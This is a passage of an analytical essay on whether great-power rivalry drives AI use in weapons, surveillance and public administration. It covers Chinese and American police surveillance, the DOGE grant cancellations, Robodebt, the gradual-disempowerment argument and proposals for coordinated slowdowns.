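There isn't even a promise covering conventional weapons. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a convention on inhumane weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. Most governments favour a mix of prohibitions and rules, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked them to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The expert group drafting the elements of an agreement had to report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026.

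The major powers have meanwhile moved further from agreement. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging the negotiators to finish their work. The United States, which had supported similar resolutions in the two previous years, voted against it, as did Russia, and China abstained. China says it favours a ban, but only on weapons that nobody can switch off once launched and that learn to exceed human expectations, so the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to buy. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries signed a joint declaration, but the United States and China did not. Elise Annett, writing for the US National Defense University, observes that armed forces that prize faster decisions tend to put less weight on shared international norms.

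Negotiators also have to define human control. If a treaty requires only that a person approve each strike, an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name complies. A stricter treaty would have to specify what the person must know and how much time they must have, and an army in a hurry is least willing to accept those limits.

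## Surveillance: rivalry or control at home?

In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of 16 million, and it relied on nearly twice as many informers. Somebody had to listen to every tapped phone call and steam open every letter. AI surveillance uses software that learns from data to identify people, follow them, predict what they will do, or read what they write and say. It removes most of a government's need for such a large staff.

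Without AI, camera footage is useful only if somebody watches it. Face recognition turns thousands of hours of video into a list of names. Other software links the records of different offices, so that a number plate, a phone number and a clinic visit all lead to the same person. Predictive software scores people on what they might do next, such as join a protest. Language models, the newest addition, can read millions of messages, including those in languages that few police officers speak, and catch a veiled joke that a list of banned words would miss.

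### How a foreign rival could matter

Governments want to catch criminals, and a government that nobody elected also wants to prevent protests. Neither motive needs a foreign rival.

Rivalry could add to these motives through fear of spies and subversion, since a government that thinks a rival is stirring up its citizens will watch them more closely. It could also increase surveillance through industrial policy. A state that wants its AI companies to beat foreign ones can give them police contracts, leaving the police with more face recognition than they would have bought for themselves. Lawmakers could also drop legal limits if they think, as Zuckerberg suggested to the Senate in 2018, that a rival without such limits will get ahead.

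These explanations predict different things. If governments fear spies, they should watch laboratories, ministries and people with foreign ties, especially when relations with the rival get worse. If they are pursuing industrial policy, they should give contracts to promising companies whether or not the local police have a problem to solve. If competition removes legal limits, officials should mention their rivals when they lift them. If governments mainly want control at home, they should buy more surveillance technology after trouble at home.

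### What Chinese police buy after a protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines three sets of records from China. The first covers 9,267 protests, public demands and threats of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from news reports. The second contains 28,023 contracts between face-recognition companies and police or other security bodies, drawn from a finance ministry database of nearly three million government contracts. The third covers those companies' software registrations and export deals.

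They then compared prefectures, the administrative level below the province, quarter by quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a number usually varies), police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

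A booming city might have both more protests and more money for cameras, so the protests may not be what drives the purchases. To rule that out, the economists used the weather, which changes the odds of a protest but should not otherwise affect police purchases. They combined 18 weather measurements, including thunder, rain and wind, with a marker for unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, because the weather matters most when people are already inclined to protest. An algorithm selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest. When the economists counted only the unrest that these combinations predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. Storms might also affect purchases by damaging the local economy, but the result barely changes after adjusting for local income and tax revenue.

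Beraja and colleagues also used the weather to test whether the technology works. Police buy the most face recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if cameras cause protests. The researchers instead compared how much unrest different places had in weather that usually encourages it. Where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more AI, the effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller, and where they had built up both AI and cameras, it was more than half smaller. AI purchases by hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the security services made no clear difference, which suggests that the result isn't just a sign of modern, well-run local government.

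The finding about protest is the least certain in the article. In the basic version, the standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from almost nothing to about half for the reduction in protest. Although the weather is random, the police chose how much AI to buy, and places that bought a lot may also have repressed people in other ways.

The evidence on companies is stronger. After winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company released about 10 more software products over two years, an increase of 49 per cent. About half of them were for commercial customers. Police contracts bring data as well as money. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people, and a company can use what it learns from so many faces to improve a product for shops. Companies that won police contracts in places with recent unrest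 were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies that won contracts from other public bodies in the same conditions. This is a big difference because few companies in the industry export at all.

Beraja and colleagues infer the political motive from the timing of a contract, and most of the products they count are small improvements. Since they studied only face recognition, they can't tell whether the boom drew engineers away from other fields. They also don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

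More importantly, the study can't show how much of the nationwide growth in purchases came from rivalry. Its method removes anything that raises purchases all over China at the same time, as a national campaign to overtake the United States could. It explains only which police forces bought more and when. Still, it counts against the idea that industrial policy alone decides who buys surveillance, because there is no reason for industrial policy to vary with thunderstorms. The police bought the software to control people, and their purchases strengthened the companies as a by-product.

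### Who buys it abroad

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,636 cross-border deals for the technology from 2008 to 2021. Among the 100 largest economies, China made 238 sales to 83 countries and the United States made 211 to 57. China sells far more surveillance AI than its size and location would suggest, but it sells other advanced technologies about as often as expected. Beraja and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Beijing's support for its AI industry and demand from its own police. The support for industry does involve rivalry, since the government openly wants to lead the world in AI.

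China also sells its surveillance AI disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. This is true of no other advanced technology in the study, and American sales show no such pattern. These governments are especially likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest, and their elections tend to become less fair around the same time. That fits the Chinese pattern, but it is weaker evidence, because a government that is already becoming more repressive might buy the software as one of many repressive measures.

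The average mature democracy made 18.2 purchases of surveillance AI, more than twice the 8.5 of the average autocracy or weak democracy. Mature democracies are richer, and the economists adjust for that when they compare regimes. The number of purchases also doesn't show how the technology is used, because the same cameras can protect a bridge or find protesters. Most of the information about the deals comes from companies' own announcements and news reports, and the economists know the price of only about 5 per cent of the deals.

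### Language models in Chinese policing and censorship

All this evidence predates the spread of language models. In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) describe how Chinese officials have used them since. The researchers work at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which the Australian government set up to advise it, and the Human Rights Foundation paid for their report. Much of their evidence comes from Chinese police announcements, state media and tenders, which show what officials want from the technology much more reliably than how well it works.

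Many Chinese cities have a "city brain", a platform that combines data from cameras and other sensors for traffic control, emergency services and the police. In 2020 a police newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system had recognized a fugitive in the street and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes. In February 2025 Hangzhou added a DeepSeek model to help process the data, and many local police forces announced similar plans that year. One county in Gansu province said its new platform could analyse the movements of suspects and vehicles. Ryan and colleagues think these uses are still at an early stage.

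Shanghai has gone further by connecting police, prosecutors and courts. A model there recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. Prosecutors who want to drop a case the model recommends prosecuting have to explain why and file an approval form. Two academics with inside access found that an earlier Shanghai system weighed more than 50 factors, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history, and that prosecutors told defendants only the result. A defence lawyer can hardly challenge a score without knowing how the software produced it.

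AI now does much of the censorship, though companies still hire people to catch political hints that the software misses. The government also tests the models themselves. Under a 2025 national standard, developers must test each model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and fewer than 5 per cent of the harmless ones. A companion set of test questions classes "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

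These tests are evidence of Beijing's priorities. They take up Chinese developers' time and make their models less useful, so a government that put winning the AI race above everything else would not require them. Beijing accepts these drawbacks, though the limit on refusing harmless questions suggests that it doesn't want to severely weaken the models either. China's largest technology companies profit from the requirement by selling censorship software to smaller ones.

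Fear of foreign subversion is harder to rule out. Ryan and colleagues note that China now includes AI safety in a national security doctrine that treats political, economic and technological risks as one system. The state is also developing models in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages to monitor what people say within China, and it wants to use them in countries along the Belt and Road, China's network of infrastructure projects abroad. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that users apparently linked to Chinese government bodies had asked ChatGPT to help design a tool for tracking Uyghurs' movements. In February 2026 it described another user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had kept notes in ChatGPT on a campaign against dissidents abroad.

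But most of these targets are critics of the government rather than agents of a rival power. Chinese officials often blame "hostile foreign forces" for protests, and if they believe it, their fear of subversion and their wish for control at home are nearly the same motive. Even if the United States became friendly, the Communist Party would still have reasons to watch Uyghurs and protesters.

### American immigration enforcement

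The United States has built its own system for finding people, mostly to deport them. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, gave Palantir about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS. In its contract documents ICE asked for software to choose whom to arrest, track who leaves the country voluntarily and manage each case through to deportation. In January 2026 ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, published an inventory of AI uses that includes another Palantir tool, which uses language models to translate and summarize tips from the public. The same month the news site 404 Media described a third, ELITE, which maps potential targets and estimates how likely each address is to be current, partly with data from the health department.

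ICE officers also carry a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at somebody's face, and the app searches government photographs, about 200 million according to leaked documents that 404 Media published. According to an internal document from the Department, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the new photographs for 15 years, even of American citizens.

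Searching so many photographs is much harder than checking a passport. Suppose that software confuses two different people only once in a million comparisons. A passport gate makes one comparison for each traveller, so it rarely goes wrong. A search through 200 million photographs makes 200 million comparisons and finds 200 wrong faces on average. Showing the officer only the closest matches helps if the right person is in the database, but someone who isn't in it can still resemble someone who is. That error rate is hypothetical, but 404 Media reported that when officers scanned a woman in Oregon twice, the app gave them two different names.

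Ryan and colleagues argue that harm from AI in democracies usually comes from neglect, whereas China causes it deliberately. ICE's tools don't fit that contrast well, because the government built them to find and remove people. The greater difference is that Americans can challenge the surveillance. In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security over its immigration operations, including the face scans. Journalists have obtained internal documents, and suppliers can refuse some kinds of work, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on surveillance.

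Rivalry with China explains little of this. Congress gave ICE about $75 billion in July 2025 to carry out Trump's promise of mass deportations. The administration describes migration as an "invasion", and in March 2025 Trump claimed that Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang inside the United States. US intelligence agencies doubted that claim, and Venezuela does not compete with the United States in AI. The administration's fear is of a foreign enemy, but it does not depend on China having an AI industry.

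The argument that competition removes legal limits has somewhat better support. Ryan and colleagues read Trump's January 2025 order on AI as letting agencies waive risk controls in the name of innovation and competitiveness. Yet agencies could already waive many such controls under Biden, and the White House rules of April 2025 kept extra duties for high-risk uses, including face recognition by the police. ICE began using Mobile Fortify before finishing the impact assessment those rules require, although agencies had a year to comply. WIRED reported in February 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security had approved the app after ending central privacy reviews and dropping its own limits on face recognition. The department approved it during a deportation campaign and justified it as a way to identify immigrants, without mentioning China.

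### Europe's bans as a test

If rivalry made such surveillance unavoidable, a rich power that competes with both China and the United States should be unable to give it up. The European Union has given up some of it. Its AI Act has prohibited several uses since 2 February 2025:

- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras
- using biometric data, such as face images, to guess somebody's race, political views or sexual orientation
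- reading people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- predicting that somebody will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- live face recognition by the police in public places, with exceptions

The Act has large exceptions. Police may use live face recognition to look for kidnapping victims and missing people, to stop an imminent terrorist attack or to find suspects in serious crimes, if national law allows it and a court or independent authority approves. Searching recorded video after the event is legal under separate rules. The Act doesn't cover national security. The EU also collects face images and fingerprints from many foreign travellers at its borders. In March 2025 Hungary allowed its police to use face recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches. Its motive was plainly domestic, and lawyers disputed whether the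 Act permitted this use.

Still, the bans show that a government can refuse some of the technology without obvious harm to its position. Stopping the police from scanning crowds doesn't slow the design of chips or language models. Competition did put pressure on the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of its other duties and presented this as help for European companies, but it left the biometric bans unchanged.

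The Act may later put European face-recognition companies at a disadvantage. If police contracts helped Chinese companies as much as Beraja and colleagues found, European companies will miss out on some of the data and money that their competitors get. They can still sell abroad, because the Act does not stop them from exporting systems that Europe's own police may not use. Germany was the second-largest exporter of surveillance AI for "smart cities" between 2008 and 2021, with 124 deals to China's 158.

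### What rivalry adds

The evidence best supports control at home as the reason governments want AI surveillance. In China that mostly means preventing unrest, and in the United States it has recently meant deporting people. Industrial policy has the next strongest support, because China's ambition to lead in AI has probably made surveillance software cheaper and better for every police force that wants it, including foreign ones. Chinese officials certainly fear subversion, but nobody has separated that from their fear of their own citizens. The claim that competition forces governments to drop legal limits has the least support in the field of surveillance, although it has clearly influenced AI policy in general.

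The American chip controls of October 2022 could provide a better test, because they suddenly made the rivalry much worse without causing protests in any Chinese city. If purchases of surveillance AI then rose fastest in prefectures with many research laboratories and foreign residents, fear of spies would deserve more weight as an explanation. If purchases kept following local unrest, the case for control at home would be stronger still.

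## Administration: AI in the decisions of public bodies

Administrative AI could affect almost everyone, whether as a taxpayer, claimant or applicant. The role of software in a public decision varies. It can provide advice, by summarizing a file or suggesting an answer, while an official decides. It can also be used for triage, sorting cases into those to pay at once, those to investigate and those to leave waiting. Sometimes its output takes effect without meaningful human review, because no official looks at it or the official who signs has neither the time nor the information to disagree.

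These degrees are hard to separate in practice. An official who has to handle 200 suggested answers a day will probably accept most of them, much as an officer can approve targets too fast to judge them. Triage can also do harm. If an office stops a family's housing benefit for six weeks while it investigates, they may lose their home even if the investigator later clears the family.

A benefits office has no foreign competitor, so great-power rivalry can affect it only through laws, budgets and orders from above. Governments usually give reasons for these. The stated reasons are imperfect evidence, because a minister can mention China to make a budget cut sound patriotic. But, as with surveillance, we should expect officials whose main motive is rivalry to at least mention it.

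### What Washington tells its agencies

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the President, issued one memo on using AI and another on buying it. The memo on use, reproduced in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), opens with Trump's January 2025 order and the aim of "global AI dominance", but its reasons after that are mostly domestic: better services, value for taxpayers and less bureaucracy. When the White House (2025) announced the memos, one official spoke of efficiency, cost and "a competitive American AI marketplace". Another complained of a "widening gap" in the adoption of AI, which he blamed largely on bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules.

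The effect of great-power rivalry on administration is clearest in what agencies buy. The US Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to use American AI products as much as possible, which gives American companies a large customer. Rivalry therefore helps to explain which companies' software a tax office chooses, but it doesn't explain why the office wants the software.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) draws a similar line between civilian and military uses. The administration justifies civilian adoption by "far greater efficiency and effectiveness", and wants all federal employees whose work could benefit to have access to advanced language models. It cites "global military preeminence" only for the armed forces. It also orders regular comparisons of AI adoption in the United States and its adversaries, but only for national security bodies.

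Civilian agencies were adopting AI before "dominance" became the slogan. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that OMB kept much of the structure it had built under Biden, including the chief AI officers whom at least 57 agencies had appointed by July 2024. Biden's officials also worried about China, so this continuity doesn't rule out rivalry as a motive. Staff cuts are another likely motive. About 300,000 people left the federal civil service in 2025, and agencies that have lost caseworkers have a reason to buy software regardless of rivalry.

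The extra duties that OMB kept in April 2025 apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The category normally includes systems that decide who gets benefits, detect fraud, assess asylum seekers or help fire federal employees. Agencies must test such a system in advance, assess its likely effects and, "when appropriate", offer a human review and an appeal. OMB sensibly applies these rules even if an official oversees the system. But an agency's chief AI officer, who also has the job of promoting AI, can waive a rule that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk calls these officers "change agents and AI advocates".

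### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The best-documented American failure so far involved ChatGPT, a publicly available chatbot. In April 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that Trump had created that January, cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million in total. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* describes how two DOGE members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, chose them. For each grant, they asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion, and requested a yes or no with an explanation of under 120 characters. They never told the chatbot what they meant by DEI.

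Staff acknowledged that they had not read the applications, according to CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"*. The projects they labelled as DEI with ChatGPT's help included an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. The cancellation letters carried the signature of the Endowment's acting chairman, but DOGE had put it there, and nobody with knowledge of the humanities had examined the grants.

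In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations of humanities grants violated the Constitution and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", as quoted in WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026).

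The government defended the cuts as a way to carry out Trump's directives, end DEI grants and reduce spending. Foreign competition played no part in them. AI did not motivate the cuts either, since Fox and Cavanaugh had set out to find DEI grants and could have searched for keywords instead. ChatGPT let them produce a reason for each cancellation without reading the file, which made it easy to cancel hundreds of grants.

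### Paperwork under AI Plus

The Chinese government has a more explicit plan for AI in public offices. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets goals up to 2035 for the existing AI Plus initiative and lists governance as one of six fields for AI, alongside science, industry, consumption, living standards and global cooperation. The State Council wants the role of AI in public governance "significantly enhanced" by 2027. It describes services that identify people's needs, plan ahead for them and handle the paperwork with AI from start to finish. It also wants AI to help supervise public tenders, where corruption is an old problem.

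The plan cites economic growth, better lives and modernization as its reasons, and names no rival. It does say that China will "take the lead" in integrating AI with the six fields, so it has some competitive ambition. A published policy may also leave out motives that officials discuss in private. Still, a government facing an ageing population and a slowing economy has reason to want faster permits even without an American threat.

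Local governments acted before the plan came out. In February 2025 Futian, a district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "digital employees" that ran on a DeepSeek language model. District officials said that the software would help with 240 kinds of task, including formatting documents and passing residents' complaints to the right office, and that it cut the time for checking documents by 90 per cent. Each program has a human "guardian" who is responsible for its work. By this account the software mostly gives advice and does triage, but the figures come from officials who want their district to look modern. The competition here is among Chinese local officials trying to impress their superiors, and a national campaign gives them a reason to announce AI projects whether or not the projects work well.

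### The score that doesn't exist

Many people outside China believe that its government already runs the most frightening form of administrative AI, the social credit system. In the popular version, an algorithm monitors every citizen and calculates a single score that determines who may travel, borrow or get a good job. US Vice President Mike Pence said in 2018 that China was building "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life".

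China has no national social credit score for individuals, according to Vincent Brussee's 2023 book *Social Credit* and Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who translates many of the official documents. Both have studied the regulations and local systems. Courts, regulators and local governments keep separate records and blacklists, many of them about companies that sell unsafe food, pollute or don't pay their debts. Most of this runs on ordinary databases with little or no AI. Some cities, such as Rongcheng, have given residents points for good behaviour, but these schemes varied widely and often had little effect. In 2020 the central government told local authorities to stop inventing punishments that had no legal basis.

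The blacklists can still do serious harm. People on the courts' list of those who ignore judgments can't buy plane tickets, and by the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy one. The journalist Liu Hu found out he was on the list when he tried to book a flight. He had lost a defamation case, and the court had rejected his apology as insincere. The list is a simple database, but once a court enters a name, ticket sellers' computers apply the ban without any effective human review.

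The State Council's 2014 plan for China's social credit system mainly cited fraud, unsafe food and a general lack of trust, and mentioned the country's competitiveness in only one phrase. The system is therefore weak evidence that rivalry drives administrative AI, and it uses little AI anyway. Language models could change that by making it easier to combine messy records from thousands of offices, but turning those records into a single score would take a political decision.

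### Sixteen more months in Europe

The EU's AI Act has banned social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment since February 2025. It permits many other public uses but classes them as high-risk. One high-risk category covers systems used to assess whether people qualify for public benefits, or to help grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Other categories cover education, recruitment, courts, policing and migration. Those who build or use high-risk systems must check the data, keep records and make sure that a competent person can intervene. A public body must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using such a system.

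A 2026 law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moves from August 2027 to August 2028, which matters to public hospitals but hardly to welfare offices. The original Act gave public bodies until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply, and Cooley also lists that date for systems intended for public authorities.

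Cooley gives the late arrival of technical standards as the main reason for the delay. This is a real reason, because companies need the standards to show that they comply. CMS's *The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI* adds two more, that the rules were too complex and that they might harm Europe's competitiveness in AI. Of all these cases, this is where foreign competition comes closest to changing the rules for public offices. The effect on them is almost accidental, since a welfare office in Lyon has no competitors but gets the same sixteen-month delay as the company that sells it software.

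European data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face important decisions based solely on automated processing. This right protects them less when an official signs the decision, because the authority can then argue that a person made it.

### How Robodebt created debts from averages

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government automates the reclaiming of benefits. It was meant to recover supposed overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023, traced it to a proposal by the Department of Human Services that became a budget measure in 2015. Great-power rivalry played no part in the scheme, and Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, wrote of ministers "on a quest for savings".

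The scheme worked like this:

1. The department obtained a person's income for the whole year from the tax office.
2. A computer spread that income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging.
3. It compared the average with the income the person had reported each fortnight while receiving benefits.
4. If the figures differed, the person got a letter asking for an explanation. Those who couldn't disprove the average, or didn't reply, could end up with a debt.

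A student might work full time for half the year, earn A$26,000 and then go back to her course. For the other 13 fortnights she claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight and truthfully reports no earnings. Averaging her earnings over the year gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, which makes it look as if she hid income while on the benefit. If the rules let her earn A$200 a fortnight and then cut the benefit by 50 cents for each further dollar, the computer calculates that she was overpaid A$400 a fortnight, a debt of A$5,200 over the 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

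This example simplifies the numbers and rules, but the scheme made the same mistake. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the data for the commission, explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that the scheme assumed stable earnings all year. That was unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, especially students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

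Averaging would have done less damage if officials had investigated mismatches. Previously they had often checked with the employer before claiming a debt, but Robodebt made recipients prove they owed nothing, using payslips up to several years old. This removed most of the work for the department, which went from checking about 20,000 cases a year to sending about 20,000 letters a week in late 2016.

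Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports a total of A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had collected about A$751 million. The royal commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

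Government lawyers advised in 2014 that income averaging didn't fit the law. Whiteford says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he warned about it in 2017, thinking "they can't possibly have done that". Tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the department kept the scheme going until November 2019. The commission's 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

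Robodebt automated simple arithmetic and did not learn from data, so rules about AI could easily miss another system like it. OMB's memo excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", however many people they affect, so a similar American system might escape the safeguards for high-impact AI. The EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion. A law that aims to protect claimants would do better to cover all automated decisions.

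Better AI wouldn't have fixed the scheme either. An annual total doesn't show when somebody earned the money, and no model could have recovered that from the total, so the department needed payslips. A learning system would also have been harder to challenge than a division by 26, for the same reason that Shanghai's prosecution scores are hard to challenge. The Dutch tax authority used a learning system to select childcare benefit claims for checks. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and that the officials who checked the claims received no explanation of the scores.

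### Would a state that doesn't need its people listen to them?

Robodebt ended because Australians could still sue their government, embarrass it and vote it out. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that such powers rest partly on something less visible, the state's need for its people. They make the same argument about the economy and culture, and think that trouble in each would make the others worse. For states it has four steps:

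1. Governments heed their citizens partly because they depend on them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI will become able to replace people in most of these roles.
3. States that make the replacement gain an advantage, so the others follow.
4. A state that no longer depends on its people has little reason to heed them, and they can no longer force it to.

The early stages might be pleasant, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services, while elections continue but matter less and less. In the worst case, people lose even the means to secure their basic needs. All of this could happen without any machine rebelling.

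Some historical evidence supports the first step. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to citizens because they don't need citizens' taxes. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The United States ended conscription in 1973 without taking the vote from anyone. Democracies also pay close attention to pensioners, most of whom neither work nor fight, because pensioners vote. Established institutions can evidently outlast some of the state's dependence on citizens that helped to create them. However, none of these examples removes all of that dependence at once. Norway still needs Norwegian police officers and judges, and a volunteer soldier can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

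The second step is mostly a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that labour's share of American national income has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. At that share, a government that taxes all income at 30 per cent collects $30 of every $100, including $18 from wages. If labour's share fell to 20 per cent, wages would supply only $6 and profits $24. The state would then depend much less on workers but would still depend on whoever owned the machines. That might produce an oligarchy before it produced a state that needed no humans. Replacement has gone furthest in narrow tasks. Chinese police departments hired fewer people after they bought face recognition, and DOGE used two young men and a chatbot instead of people who knew the field.

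The claim about competition is strongest for armies, where Hegseth has ordered speed, citing a race, and much weaker for civil servants. A company that refuses to automate may go bankrupt, but a nuclear power can take an extra week to issue a permit without endangering its survival. Careless automation can also weaken a state, as Australia found when it had to repay hundreds of millions of dollars. Kulveit and colleagues list two further incentives, cheaper administration and more control over officials and citizens, and both fit the cases of the past decade better than geopolitics does. Their argument therefore depends less on rivalry than it first appears, and a treaty between Washington and Beijing would leave much of the danger in place.

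Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the last step, objecting that Kulveit and colleagues let technology determine what society does. In their account, he argues, feedback loops only make things worse and nobody organizes serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements and fight over it, perhaps long before machines are capable enough to replace them. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation that a technological singularity is coming.

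Jedlička is right that people resist, but his historical examples come from times when governments needed people. Kulveit and colleagues predict that governments will stop needing them, and expect AI to help the state foresee and suppress unrest. Resistance would therefore have to succeed early, while strikes, lawsuits and elections still worked. Australia had all three, and the error in Robodebt was simple arithmetic, yet the government took more than four years to stop the scheme.

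## Can the rivals slow down together?

Critics of Robodebt had to persuade only one government, but critics of the AI race must also answer the argument that any country that stops alone will lose. On this view, their warnings may all be true and still change nothing, because a country that acts on them falls behind a rival that doesn't.

The reply that stopping alone leaves much of the danger in place is correct. But most critics want the rivals to stop together, so the reply defeats their argument only if nobody can arrange that. There are four options: one side can hold back by itself, companies can agree on a pace, states can sign an agreement and inspect each other, or each state can threaten to sabotage any rival that gets too close to superintelligence.

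### Holding back alone

How much a country loses by pausing depends on how far ahead it is. In September 2026 Trump told reporters that the United States led China "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If he is right, the United States could pause for six months and still be at least six months ahead, even if China continued at full speed. It is hard to claim both that the lead is this large and that any pause would be fatal. Trump nevertheless said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

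The lead may be much smaller than assumed, since the test scores Abiri cites put the two countries almost level. A pause also achieves little unless somebody uses it, for example to finish safety research or negotiate. Otherwise the same race resumes six months later with a closer rival.

One rival can go first, as President Richard Nixon did in 1969 when he gave up American biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. A treaty banning them followed in 1972, but it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built up an enormous biological weapons programme in violation of it. Nixon could accept the risk because the United States had nuclear weapons and didn't need biological ones. A government won't think it can do without superintelligence if it expects the technology to determine who rules the world.

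One-sided restraint therefore works best when it gives up little or none of a country's lead. A country can protect its models from theft and keep software out of nuclear launch decisions whatever its rival does. It can also refuse to run a system that has failed its safety tests, since a system nobody can control is no use to its owner. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on safety both alone and with others, and much of what it could do alone would give up little or none of its lead.

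### The companies' promises

Some of the people building the technology have asked for a slower pace. Employees did so in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei did so in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

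The Indian news agency ANI reported the replies. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, posted "Dario is right". A few days later, Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

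Anthropic and OpenAI promised the part of Amodei's plan that a company can carry out without trusting its competitors. Evaluators with access to a company's systems make it harder to hide a dangerous result, but they don't slow anybody down. A joint limit on speed requires every leading company to join and comply. If five companies sign and each is 90 per cent likely to comply, independently of the others, the chance that all five comply is 59 per cent. The signatories would also need permission, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less. The limit would not cover Chinese companies, so Amodei's second step probably can't achieve much without his third.

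On 29 September the White House offered a weaker measure, an accord signed by Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a dedicated board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord leaves the speed of development to the companies, and a company could carry on even if its auditor found that it was breaking its own rules.

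### How inspectors could check an agreement

States would have more power to enforce a limit, but each would need to know that the other was complying. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". That is true of software, which anyone can copy on to a disk. However, training a leading model also takes a huge number of specialized chips, and inspectors can count those. An agreement could work like this:

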